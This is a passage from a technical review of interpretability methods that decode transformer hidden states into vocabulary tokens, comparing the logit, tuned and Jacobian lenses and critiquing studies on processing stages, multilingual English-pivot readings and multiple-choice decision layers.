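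$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{JLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{Norm}_{\mathrm{final}}(J_l h_l)\big)$$

The average covers every pair of positions $t$ and $t' \geq t$ in 1,000 text passages of 128 tokens, so it includes effects on later tokens as well as on the next one. For Sonnet 4.5, the calculation stopped at the second-to-last layer, which gave slightly cleaner readings. Averaging over many contexts is meant to separate a general disposition to say a word from how it is used in one particular prompt. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_l$ is the identity matrix.

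This solves the problem of swapped coordinates. In the second toy model, the derivatives pass through weights that take the two numbers in the opposite order, so the columns of $J_l$ are swapped too. Multiplying the swapped matrix by the swapped state gives the same result as before. A well-fitted tuned lens also gives the same result after the swap. If the later layers are linear, as in the example with two capitals, both methods give the same matrix, and neither can be used to tell when the answer formed.

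The tuned lens and the Jacobian differ when something in the hidden state predicts the output without causing it. For example, an early layer may contain signs that the answer will be a colour. The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it learns to turn those signs into a likely colour word. The Jacobian reflects them only if changing them changes the output.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the methods on six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a known concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They recorded the highest rank the concept reached at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for multi-step facts and associations, and substantial for multilingual prompts, arithmetic with several operations, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing on the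 rhyme and association prompts, where the next token at the chosen position is a line break or a full stop.

In the prompt about Mars, the Jacobian lens shows " color", then " Mars", then " red". The logit lens also shows " Mars" and " red" at the same upper layers, but below 58% of the depth it shows fragments such as "vah" and "valea". When the model computes 3² − 2 in the background, both lenses show " nine" and then " seven", but only the Jacobian lens also shows " arithmetic" and " math" at lower layers. The researchers still describe the logit lens as quite useful in practice.

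They also compared the lenses by removing each one's direction for the same intermediate concept. Removing the Jacobian lens's direction changed the output about twice as much, in KL divergence, as removing the logit or tuned lens's direction. This suggests that the two older lenses are weaker for interventions but still have some use, although Barez and colleagues call them largely useless for that purpose.

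The Jacobian lens, though, is the worst of the three at predicting the next token through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues regard this as a strength, because the lens is meant to show what the model is working on. *Silent Alarm* (2026) also warns against reading the lens's distribution as a next-token prediction and describes it as content that the model could put into words. An accurate logit lens reading need not be a prediction either, since " Mars" in a middle layer is not a guess at the next word of the sentence.

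The Jacobian lens also has problems. It multiplies a derivative, which describes the effect of small changes, by the entire hidden state, which is not small. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the resulting error in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* and find that the measured influence concentrates on a few positions and a short stretch of upcoming text, so the average over all later tokens mostly reflects the nearest ones. One matrix for all contexts may also be too coarse. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each cluster.

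Most of the evidence that the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens comes from its inventors and from Anthropic's large models. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) compares the two on Minerva-7B, a much smaller model, by searching for prompts where the model suppresses a word that is readable inside it. The Jacobian lens identified 25 such prompts and the logit lens 21. The lenses disagreed on four prompts, all in the same direction, which would happen by chance one time in eight (p = 0.125). The direction agrees with the Anthropic results, but four cases are too few to confirm them.

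### What the vocabulary can't express

Every lens described so far returns a distribution over tokens for any vector. Even a random vector has its largest dot product with some token in the vocabulary, so a top-1 token is no evidence that the layer holds a word-like idea. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, points out that middle layers may be doing work unrelated to choosing a word.

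Many ideas have no single token. Gurnee and colleagues list this among the main limits of the Jacobian lens, and it applies equally to the other lenses. The problem is worse for some languages. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) ask models to rewrite words from one script in another. They illustrate the process with Llama 2 because its tokeniser has tokens for whole characters in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Newer tokenisers such as Llama 3's break these characters into bytes, so the lens returns unreadable fragments.

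Their main lens result shows how the vocabulary can shape an interpretation. When a model rewrites the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, pieces of the word in Latin letters appear in the middle and upper layers before the Devanagari characters do. The model might use a Latin spelling as an intermediate step, or it might represent only the word's sound, which the lens can show only as the nearest available tokens. As evidence beyond the lens, Gurgurov and colleagues moved the outputs of individual attention heads between runs, and five heads were enough to switch the output of Llama 3.1 8B from Latin letters to Devanagari.

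Words can express only a small part of a hidden state, but that part matters a great deal for what the model reports. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the hidden states when a model was about to talk about a given concept, and subtracted the average over other concepts. The best combination of 16 word directions explained only 6–7% of the remaining variance. They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, and swapped one item for another in only this part of the hidden state. The new item reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the other 93% or so did so in 5% of trials. The result is weaker evidence about computations that end in something other than naming a concept.

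### Lens accuracy and probe accuracy

A probe doesn't use the vocabulary, so it can show whether a layer distinguishes true sentences from false ones without a token that means "true". If the probe is accurate, the information can be extracted from that layer. Kongmanee notes that this standard is often too easy to meet, because hidden states have so many dimensions that a classifier can separate almost any simple categories.

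High accuracy with the logit lens implies more than high accuracy with a probe, because the right answer is then readable along a direction that the model uses at its output, and no one fitted anything to find it. Low lens accuracy doesn't show that the answer is absent. In the toy model with swapped coordinates, a probe trained on layer 1 could recover exactly what a probe recovers from the original model. Probe and lens results can therefore disagree without either being wrong.

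The tuned lens falls between the two. Like a probe, it is trained, but it is trained to match the model's output and keeps the model's unembedding matrix. For the largest GPT-2, the map at each layer has about 2.6 million parameters, whereas a new unembedding matrix would have 80 million. Belrose and colleagues found that learning a new matrix takes much more training and often gives worse predictions.

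Even when the logit lens is accurate, it decodes a layer's output along the directions that the unembedding matrix uses at the last step of the computation. Layer 13 has its own weights and may use different directions in layer 12's output.

### Decodable and used

Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, describe a case in which the lens's top-ranked token differs from the answer the hidden state produces. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the lens at layer 20 on the word " Tower" ranks " France" first and " Paris" third. When they inserted this hidden state at the same layer into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the answer changed from " Rome" to " Paris". The new sentence called for a city, and the later layers used the hidden state's information about the city even though the lens had ranked the country first.

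Gurnee and colleagues tested more systematically whether a model uses the words that can be read from its layers, with short passages in a language that the text never names. For a Spanish passage, the word " Spanish" is readable in the Jacobian lens at similar rates whether the model has to name the language, answer a question that depends on it, continue the passage or detect a foreign sentence in it. The researchers then swapped the direction for " Spanish" with the one for " French". When asked for the language, the model now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the swap changed the answers to the questions almost every time and left the other two tasks largely unaffected, so the model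 used the readable word for some tasks but not for others.

The model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens. It can continue a text with a fixed line width and break the lines at about the right place, so it must track the number of characters. No number words appear in the lens as it does this, and swapping the directions for numbers doesn't move the line break. When the researchers asked how long a line was, number words appeared at 20 positions, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65.

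An empty reading is therefore hard to interpret. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines two models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly and one ordinary small model. It concludes that the Jacobian lens can't distinguish content a model lacks from content it holds but isn't using. Between 0.7 and 2.4 words were readable at once in these models, compared with about 25 in the original study. The largest model had the lowest number, and the models ranked in the same order by how well the lens could decode their layers. The paper therefore treats the numbers as limits of the lens rather than of the models' memory.

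Ablation and patching are the usual ways to test whether a readable token matters, but what a result shows depends on how the intervention is done. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) subtract the hidden state's component along the answer token's direction, multiplied by a strength of 1, 3, 5 or 10, and report whichever strength changes the answer's probability most. A strength of 1 removes the component, while a strength of 10 replaces it with one nine times as large in the opposite direction. If the output changes at a strength of 10, the direction can influence the answer, but this is weaker evidence that the model was relying on it before the intervention.

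### Agreement between methods in recent models

In a study of written reasoning, Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with two other readouts on recent open models. At each reasoning step, they checked whether the final answer was already settled. They counted it as settled if the lens gave the correct answer token a probability above 0.3.

One comparison was with Patchscopes, which uses the model itself as the decoder. A researcher takes a hidden state from one run and inserts it into a run on a different prompt, written to make the model describe or repeat whatever is at that position. The later layers then produce ordinary text. The hidden state doesn't need to match the output's coordinates, because the layers that normally process it do so again. The description can also be longer than one token. However, those layers may add information that the hidden state didn't contain,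 and the wording of the new prompt can influence the result.

The logit lens and Patchscopes agreed on 75.6% of the steps at middle depth and on 74.7% at the final layer. In almost all the other cases, Patchscopes found the answer and the logit lens didn't. Li and colleagues infer that the logit lens is conservative, meaning that it misses some answers but rarely shows one that isn't there. The final-layer figure suggests another reason for the disagreement. At that layer the logit lens gives the model's real output, so a decoding error by the lens can't explain the difference. The two methods differ there because the next word of a reasoning step is usually not the answer, even when the hidden state contains enough information to identify it.

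The tuned lens and the logit lens gave the same yes-or-no result in at least 99.2% of cases, across four combinations of model and benchmark. On GPT-Neo, by contrast, only one of the two lenses worked. This test is also easier than the one Belrose and colleagues used, because two lenses can agree on whether one token passes a threshold and still differ widely on the rest of the vocabulary. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the earlier bias of several bits is gone.

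The weakness in early layers persists. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gives meaningful readings in the first third of the layers, and no two of them agree. From about 38% to 58% of the depth, the Jacobian lens often shows concepts that the logit lens misses. The logit lens begins to show them at about 62%. Gurgurov and colleagues restricted their lens analysis to the last ten layers, where the readings were coherent. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the first third lacks content that words could express or holds it in a form their lens can't read.

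## Processing stages when a model continues ordinary text

In the first logit lens plots of GPT-2, the predictions went from nonsense to shallow guesses to better ones across the layers. Researchers have since used observations like this to describe the stages a model goes through whenever it continues a text. A processing stage is a range of layers in which intermediate predictions, or the effects of interventions, share a pattern that differs from those in the layers before and after. Such a description is testable only if researchers choose a measure before they look for the boundary between stages. The boundary should then reappear on new text, and ideally with another measure that has different weaknesses.

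### What an account of stages can claim

The weakest claim is that the readings change with depth. Two stronger and separate claims are that the layers do different kinds of work and that the change happens at a sharp boundary.

The readings alone can't show what work the layers do. Suppose " the" has a logit of 2.25 at every layer, while " Paris" starts at 0 and gains 0.5 per layer. The top-1 token is " the" up to layer 4 and " Paris" from layer 5 onwards. The readings fall into two ranges, although every layer changes the logits in the same way. To show that the work changes, researchers have to intervene, for example by removing layers at different depths and comparing how much the predictions worsen.

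Averaging over prompts can also hide how suddenly the answer appears. Suppose the answer becomes the top prediction at layer 11 in one prompt, at layer 12 in the next, and so on up to layer 20 in the tenth. The share of prompts with the answer on top then rises by a tenth per layer, which looks gradual even though the change within each prompt is sudden.

### Common words first

Gupta and colleagues measured the early guesses in four models (GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B). They cut passages from English Wikipedia at random points, had each model predict the next token, and used published tuned lenses to find the top-1 token at every layer. They also sorted the vocabulary into four groups by how often each token occurs in Wikipedia. The ten most common tokens make up about a quarter of the text, the next 90 make up 16–20%, the next 900 16–21%, and the tens of thousands of remaining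 tokens 35–40%.

In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens account for more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer, but only about a third of the final predictions. Tokens outside the thousand most common account for about 10% of the early predictions. The other three models show a similar trend.

Later layers replace most of these guesses. When Pythia's first-layer guess is one of the ten most common tokens, the final prediction is a different token about 80% of the time. That rises to nearly 100% for guesses outside the hundred most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "Guess-then-Refine".

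The 80% figure needs a baseline. The token "the" makes up only 4–5% of the text, so a readout that returned "the" for every prompt would also disagree with most final predictions, even though no later layer had revised anything.

The same study finds that function words become readable before content words. Using 100,000 prefixes, Gupta and colleagues labeled each predicted word by part of speech and recorded the first layer at which it reached rank 1. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" reached rank 1 at around layer 5 of 32 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. Because a word can reach rank 1 and lose it again, they also recorded the last layer at which each word crossed a given rank, and the order stayed the same.

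The result for function words is not fully independent of the frequency result, because most function words are very common tokens. A readout that starts from " the" by default is right from the start whenever the answer is " the". Recording the last crossing doesn't solve this, because a correct default never has to change. Comparing function words and content words that are equally common would better show whether grammar matters as well as frequency.

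### Whether the tuned lens supplies the common words

Training the tuned lens on KL divergence may itself favour common words. Let $z$ be whatever information the lens can extract from a layer. If the lens is flexible enough, the reading with the lowest average divergence is the average of the final distributions over all prompts that share the same $z$:

$$q(\cdot \mid z) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,p_{\mathrm{final}} \mid z\,]$$

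When a layer has no usable information about the prompt, $z$ is the same for every prompt, and the best prediction is the average next-token distribution over all text, which is close to the overall token frequencies.

Suppose there are only three prompts, and the model's final distribution gives " the" a probability of 0.4 on each. The remaining 0.6 goes to " Paris" on one prompt, " Rome" on another and " Oslo" on the last. A trained lens that can't distinguish the prompts gives " the" 0.4 and each city 0.2. It therefore ranks " the" first on every prompt, while the final layer ranks a city first. The early " the" prediction comes from the lens's training, even though the change looks like the model guessing and then refining its guess.

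Gupta and colleagues consider this objection in their appendices. One of their controls compares each token's average probability under the tuned lens with its average at the final layer of Pythia-6.9B. The two match closely, so the lens doesn't give common tokens too much probability overall. However, a lens that falls back on token frequencies would also pass this test. In the example with three cities, " the" averages 0.4 both under the lens and in the final output.

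They also argue that a bias from training should appear at every layer, since the loss function is the same for all of them, whereas common tokens dominate only in early layers. But if the objection is right, the lens should fall back on common tokens only where it can extract little information, so the fallback should fade as later layers provide more, as it does in the plots.

In the most demanding control, Gupta and colleagues retrained the lens after reducing the contribution of the token "the" to the training loss by a factor of 1,000, so that it influenced training about as much as a token from the third frequency group. "The" remained the second most frequent top guess in early layers. This counts against the idea that the lens favours "the" merely because that token was so common in training. But the other very common tokens kept their full weight. Because the lens can affect logits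 only through the model's fixed unembedding matrix, learning to raise " a" or " of" may also raise " the".

The plain logit lens shows the opposite pattern. In early layers, most of its top guesses come from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the logit lens's failure to decode early layers, and note that by far the most tokens fall outside the top thousand. Their explanation is reasonable, but it means that the finding about common words depends on the tuned lens. Their early-exit experiments also decode with the tuned lens, so those experiments can't confirm the finding independently. The patching experiment on multiple-choice questions doesn't use the lens, but it concerns a transition in the middle of the network rather than the early layers.

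The result still shows what information is available at each depth. From the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, an affine map can recover little about the next token beyond which tokens are common, and it can recover steadily more from later layers. This doesn't establish whether " the" is a candidate in the model's own computation. One could test this by giving the lens the average hidden state instead of the real one. If the early guesses hardly changed, they would come from the lens. One could also remove the direction for " the" at layer 1 and see whether this affects later layers.

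### The four-stage account

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined lens readings with interventions that don't use a lens. They deleted individual layers from four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, or swapped two neighbouring layers, and compared the output with the intact model's. The models kept 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy, and most of the damage came from changes to the early and final layers.

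Deleting the first layer ruined every model, and the output spread over a huge number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in some models, although GPT-2 largely kept its predictions. In the middle of the network, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one, so those layers seem to depend only weakly on their exact order.

From these and other measurements, some of which also cover Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 models, Lad and colleagues propose four stages.

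| Stage | Proposed work | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Joins neighbouring tokens into words and names | High entropy, far from the final output |
| Feature engineering | Builds up meanings that depend on the context | Entropy still high |
| Prediction ensembling | Turns those features into candidates for the next token | Entropy and KL divergence fall steadily from about the middle |
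| Residual sharpening | Pushes down unsuitable candidates | The distribution narrows further |

(The paper at one point calls the KL divergence in the early and middle layers low. This must be a slip, because it goes on to report a steady fall from the middle onwards.)

Detokenization has the most direct evidence. Heads in early layers attend mainly to nearby tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. Lad and colleagues also found heads that assemble words from their pieces. One of these, in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B, moves information from the earlier pieces of a word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece, but doesn't show this pattern on random tokens. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) also describes rebuilding whole words as a core process in language models. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to trace the process to layer 1 of Llama2-7B,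 at least for English. Attention in that layer carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the MLP combines it with the last piece's own embedding.

To study the feature engineering stage, Lad and colleagues trained probes to tell whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "bank" in a sentence about a river and one about a robbery. The probes' accuracy rises through the early layers, peaks near the middle and then declines. The logit lens's predictions have high entropy at the same depths, so they infer that the model has meanings available but isn't yet using them to predict. But the high entropy might also come from the lens, if these layers use coordinates that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode.

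Lad and colleagues supported prediction ensembling partly by counting two types of MLP neurons. Prediction neurons strongly raise the logits of a few tokens, and suppression neurons strongly lower the logits of a few. They multiplied each neuron's output vector by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it affects. Prediction neurons start to appear around the middle of the model, and their density peaks about 85% of the way through. The KL divergence falls fastest where prediction neurons become more common.

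To see whether such neurons work together, the researchers trained probes to predict from 24 tokens of context whether the next token ends in "-ing". Probes that combined several prediction neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model's own top-1 prediction. This supports the idea that the neurons work as an ensemble, but it doesn't show that the model combines them the way the probes do.

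Near the end of the model, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons and the MLPs write larger vectors. Lad and colleagues also ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating a block from the second half of the model narrowed the final distribution, which is consistent with those layers sharpening the prediction.

The deletion and swapping results support the claim that processing changes with depth, but they distinguish at most three regions rather than four: the first layers, a robust middle and, in some models, the last layers. The middle contains both feature engineering and much of prediction ensembling, so the boundary between these two stages depends on the probes, the lens and the neuron counts. The neuron counts aren't independent of the lens, because both use the unembedding matrix. If a neuron in layer 10 promoted " Paris" in coordinates that don't match that matrix, it would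 not count as a prediction neuron, and the lens would not show " Paris".

Other evidence suggests that the final layers don't always sharpen the prediction. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about families, each ending with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". In almost all the models, the logit lens puts less probability on family words such as "daughter" in the final layers than in the layers just before them, and entropy rises again. The researchers suggest that the last layers may make the model's confidence better match its accuracy. Perhaps these layers narrow the distribution when it is too broad and broaden it when it is too narrow. Ordinary text and stories with one correct answer would then give opposite results.

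Lad and colleagues describe the boundaries between stages as approximate, allow for several stages within a single layer, and note that individual tokens may follow different paths from the average. Curth and colleagues cite a different division by Queipo-de Llano and colleagues (2025), with three stages that mix in context, compress it and then refine the output. In the family stories, the answers become readable about two-thirds of the way through the network, but the depth varies between model families, with Phi-4 the earliest and the Qwen2.5 models the latest. These models have similar architectures, so Curth and colleagues suspect that differences in training determine how early the hidden states line up with the output vocabulary. If so, the readings could change at different depths in two models even if both do the same processing at the same depth.

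### Multilingual models and the English detour

When a model produces text in a language other than English, the logit lens often shows English in the middle layers. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, using Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. One of their tasks shows the model four French words with Chinese translations and asks for the translation of a fifth. They chose words that are single tokens in both Chinese and English, so the lens gives one probability for the Chinese answer and one for its English equivalent.

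Given the French word "fleur", the final layer correctly ranks the Chinese word for "flower" first, while intermediate layers decode to the English "flower". Averaged over many prompts, the 70B model's 80 layers fall into three phases:

- In layers 1–40, the entropy is about 14 bits, close to the maximum of 15 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and neither language has noticeable probability.
- In layers 41–70, the entropy is only 1–2 bits and the English word dominates.
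- In layers 71–80, the entropy stays low and the Chinese word takes over.

The same order appears in the smaller models and in a task where the model fills in a missing word. When the model only has to repeat a word, the detour through English is weaker, and in Chinese the correct word becomes more probable alongside its English equivalent. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenisation matters here, since all of their Chinese words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French words, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian.

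They avoided the tuned lens because it would learn to turn an intermediate "flower" into the Chinese word, hiding the English phase. The logit lens has the opposite weakness, since its flat readings in the first 40 layers may only mean that it can't decode those layers.

Wendler and colleagues argue that during the English phase, the middle layers represent a concept that belongs to no particular language. English made up almost 90% of Llama 2's training text, so such a concept may lie closest to its English word, and the lens would then show "flower". The lens would also show "flower" if, as is popularly believed, language models work in English and translate just before output.

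To support their interpretation, they measured how strongly the hidden state points in directions that the unembedding vectors use, which they call token energy. It is about 20% until layer 70, then rises to 30% as Chinese replaces English. So most of the hidden state in the English phase has little to do with choosing an immediate token. This is consistent with a concept that isn't tied to a language, but it doesn't prove that there is one, because a model that held the English word along with a lot of information about the context could also have low token energy.

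Trinley, Nakai and colleagues (2025), in *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*, tested whether the detour depends on the training data. They compared Aya-23-8B, which was trained on a balanced mix of languages, with the mostly English Llama 3.1 8B and with a Llama 2 model adapted to Chinese. On English-to-Chinese translation, English dominates in Llama 3.1 until the last layers, while Chinese dominates most layers of the adapted model. In Aya-23, English is still the strongest language in layers 20–27, but several others appear alongside it, including Japanese, which is neither the source nor the target.

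The intermediate language changes with the training data, so English is probably not a necessary intermediate step for language models in general. This doesn't show whether the middle layers represent a translated word or a concept that lies near certain words, since more Chinese training data could affect either one. The Japanese readings are also somewhat uncertain because Chinese and Japanese share many characters. The word lists keep the overlap small, but shared tokens may still account for part of the signal.

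Interventions are better suited to the question. Gurgurov and colleagues used five attention heads to switch the script of Llama 3.1's output, so a few components can control the output's form. This fits the idea that a separate step selects that form. A direct test of the English detour would replace only what is specific to English in the middle layers and check whether the Chinese answer changes.

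### Whether the later layers do new work

Deeper models may be wasting much of their depth if their second half mostly adjusts an existing prediction. Csordás, Manning and Potts examined this in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They used ten school-level maths problems for most measurements and repeated the main measurements on other Llama and Qwen models.

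They first compared the size of each layer's update with the size of the residual stream. The ratio is fairly steady in the first half of the model, drops sharply around the middle and rises again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the stream grows as layers add to it. Most layers in the first half also partly cancel what is already in the stream, while later layers mostly strengthen it.

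They then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping an early layer changes these updates a lot, while skipping one from the second half changes them little. Yet the late layers matter about as much as the early ones for the current prediction, so they seem to make useful contributions that hardly depend on one another.

A variant of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier positions in the text and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had almost no effect, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture partly explains this, because a change at an earlier position can reach later ones only through attention in the layers above the skipped one. But a layer just past the middle of an 80-layer model still has more than 30 layers above it, so this limit can't explain a steep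 drop in the effect at that point.

The logit lens's KL divergence from the final output starts to fall, and its top five tokens start to match the final ones, at about the depth where the other measures change. This agreement is the best evidence so far that the model's processing itself changes at a fairly sharp boundary, because several of the measures don't involve the unembedding matrix. But the main figures come from a single model and a narrow kind of text.

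Csordás and colleagues go further and argue that extra depth doesn't add new kinds of computation. They trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model. The maps had the lowest error between layers at the same relative depth, as would happen if the larger model spread the same computation over more layers. This is suggestive, but the error is measured over the entire hidden state, so a new computation that used only a few directions could strongly affect the answer while barely changing the error.

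They also expected models to use later layers more on harder problems, but found no such trend with harder maths problems or with questions that combine more facts. Curth and colleagues returned to this question with the family stories, where they could vary the number of relationships to combine from 2 to 10. The answer is a single token, so they could look at one position instead of averaging over a long answer.

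For most of the smaller models, the lens's accuracy starts to rise at the same layer for easy and hard stories. In the largest ones, including Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, it starts to rise several layers earlier for easy stories. The models are also less accurate on hard stories, which makes the start of the rise harder to locate. Patching, which doesn't rely on the lens, shows that information about a relationship generally starts moving to other positions at an earlier layer in longer stories than in shorter ones. Curth and colleagues describe the evidence in these pretrained models as limited.

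The effect became clearer in GPT-2 and Pythia models trained on the stories. When training updated all the weights, the models used more of their layers to combine relationships, and the lens showed the answers to harder stories appearing later, but the models lost their general ability to predict text. Models trained with LoRA, which trains only small additions to the existing weights, kept that ability. In the lens readings, they still reached easy and hard answers at similar depths, although patching showed that they too used more layers for longer stories.

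A small experiment by Csordás and colleagues suggests a similar trade-off. They trained models with 244 million parameters on maths problems and found that the models used more of their layers on the answers if they were never trained to predict the questions. Predicting ordinary text means matching a distribution over many possible continuations, which may take up layers that a model could otherwise use to work out an answer.

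## Answering multiple-choice questions: finding the options, then choosing one

Each option in a multiple-choice question has a label such as A, B, C or D, which is usually a single token. Researchers using the logit lens therefore know which tokens to look for and can follow the rank of each one through every layer. Free-text answers are harder to follow because they can begin with many different words. With four options, guessing gives a baseline accuracy of 25%. Researchers can also reorder the options to change the correct letter while keeping the question the same.

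When the options are lettered, the model has to find the right answer and also match it to the letter the prompt gives it. Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, isolated the matching task with prompts that already contain the answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours to choose from. Every model they tested could name the colour as a word, but some did badly when they had to give the letter. So when the lens shows a wrong letter, the model may have failed at either task.

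### Collecting the labels

Gupta and colleagues again used tuned lenses, this time to follow the labels through the same four models they had studied on ordinary text. Each prompt contained four worked examples followed by a question. The four tasks were answering exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects; judging whether a film review is positive or negative; judging whether one sentence follows from another; and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

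On average, the valid labels start low in the vocabulary ranking and reach the top ranks within roughly the first half of the model. Gupta and colleagues call this phase option collection. In the remaining layers, which they call the option-reasoning phase, the labels stay near the top but change places. In Pythia-6.9B, the top-ranked letter on MMLU keeps changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On the film reviews, "positive" is the top-ranked label on average until the last layer. The other models have similar biases, and GPT2-XL has extreme ones.

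These averages don't show when the model settles on an answer to a particular question. Suppose the two sentiment labels always hold the top two ranks, and "positive" comes first on 70% of the prompts, so the average ranks are 1.3 and 1.7. A layer would produce these averages if it ranked the correct label first for every review in a set that was 70% positive, but also if it ranked "positive" first for a random 70% of the reviews. Calling what happens in the second half "reasoning" therefore claims more than the averages show.

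The worked examples may also account for part of the labels' rise, because they show the model which labels to use. Wiegreffe and colleagues compared prompts with three examples and with none in Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Accuracy was similar, but the last few layers pushed the predicted letter far above the rest of the vocabulary, and gave it nearly all the probability, only when the prompt included examples. In this model, the examples seem to affect the form of the answer more than which option the model chooses.

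### Moving a hidden state between tasks

Gupta and colleagues tested the two phases with activation patching:

1. They ran the model on a film review and saved the hidden state at the last position after some layer.
2. They ran it on an MMLU question and inserted the saved state at the last position after the same layer.
3. They let the remaining layers run as usual and recorded whether the answer was an MMLU letter, a sentiment label or something else.
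4. They repeated this for every layer.

When they inserted the state at the last position in an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with A, B, C or D. The hidden states at all earlier positions still came from the MMLU prompt, so attention in later layers could fetch the right kind of label from them. When they inserted the state past the middle of the model, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". By that depth, the state at the last position determined the kind of label, and the remaining layers no longer corrected it.

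This test doesn't decode any intermediate layer, so its evidence doesn't depend on the lens. Gupta and colleagues did use the lens to predict where the switch would occur. They chose the first layer at which the valid labels fill the top ranks (the top four for MMLU, the top two for the reviews). The prediction was good for GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B and Llama2-7B but too late for Llama3-8B. In that model, a lowercase letter sometimes takes one of the top four ranks on MMLU. On the reviews, " neutral" competes with the two valid labels, and in one example it still ranks second at layers 27 and 28. That label is sensible for a film review, but the prompt doesn't allow it, so the late prediction may be due more to the strict criterion than to the lens's readings.

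Patching supports the claim that the model settles the kind of label around the middle layers, but it doesn't show that the choice between labels comes later, because the test counts "positive" and "negative" as the same outcome. The curve would look the same if a single layer brought both the set of labels and the finished answer to the last position. One way to tell these cases apart would be to check whether the patched model gives the sentiment of the review that the inserted state came from. If it did so as soon as sentiment labels appeared, the inserted state would already have contained the choice.

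### The decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, avoid the problem with averages by following whichever option the model finally chooses instead of a fixed letter. At each layer, they use the plain logit lens to rank the option labels against one another, so that with four options the ranks run from 1 to 4. They then average the rank of the finally chosen option over all questions. If $\bar{r}_l$ is this average at layer $l$, the decision layer is the one with the largest drop:

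$$l_{\mathrm{decision}} = \arg\max_l\,(\bar{r}_{l-1} - \bar{r}_l)$$

The formula in the paper reverses the two terms, which would select the largest rise, but the text clearly describes the largest drop. The definition doesn't involve the correct answer. It also differs from the definition used in studies of false demonstrations, where the critical layer is the one at which accuracy with correct and incorrect examples begins to diverge.

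The measure compares only the option letters with each other, so a letter with a logit of −1 ranks first if the other three have −2, even when thousands of other tokens score higher. It therefore reflects only the choice between options, not option collection. For the same reason, accuracy at an intermediate layer is not the same as the accuracy from stopping there and taking the top token of the whole vocabulary.

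Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal tested four instruction-tuned models, which are models trained further to follow instructions, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used 100 questions from each of four datasets and reduced every question to four options. These are the results for CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge:

| Model | Decision layer | Average rank of the chosen option, before → at the layer | Accuracy before → at the layer | Final accuracy |
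|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.42 → 1.01 | 0.26 → 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.54 → 1.52 | 0.24 → 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.45 → 1.73 | 0.30 → 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.97 → 1.36 | 0.45 → 0.68 | 0.76 |

(The captions in the paper disagree about the accuracies. One describes them as readings from two neighbouring layers, while another describes them as averages over all layers before the decision layer and all layers from it onwards. The ranks do come from neighbouring layers, which makes them the safer evidence for a sudden change.)

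At layer 24 in Qwen, the average rank of the option the model finally chooses is close to 2.5, the value expected from a random order, so the lens shows almost nothing of the coming choice. At layer 25, the average rank over 100 questions is 1.01, which means the final choice already ranks first in 99 of them.

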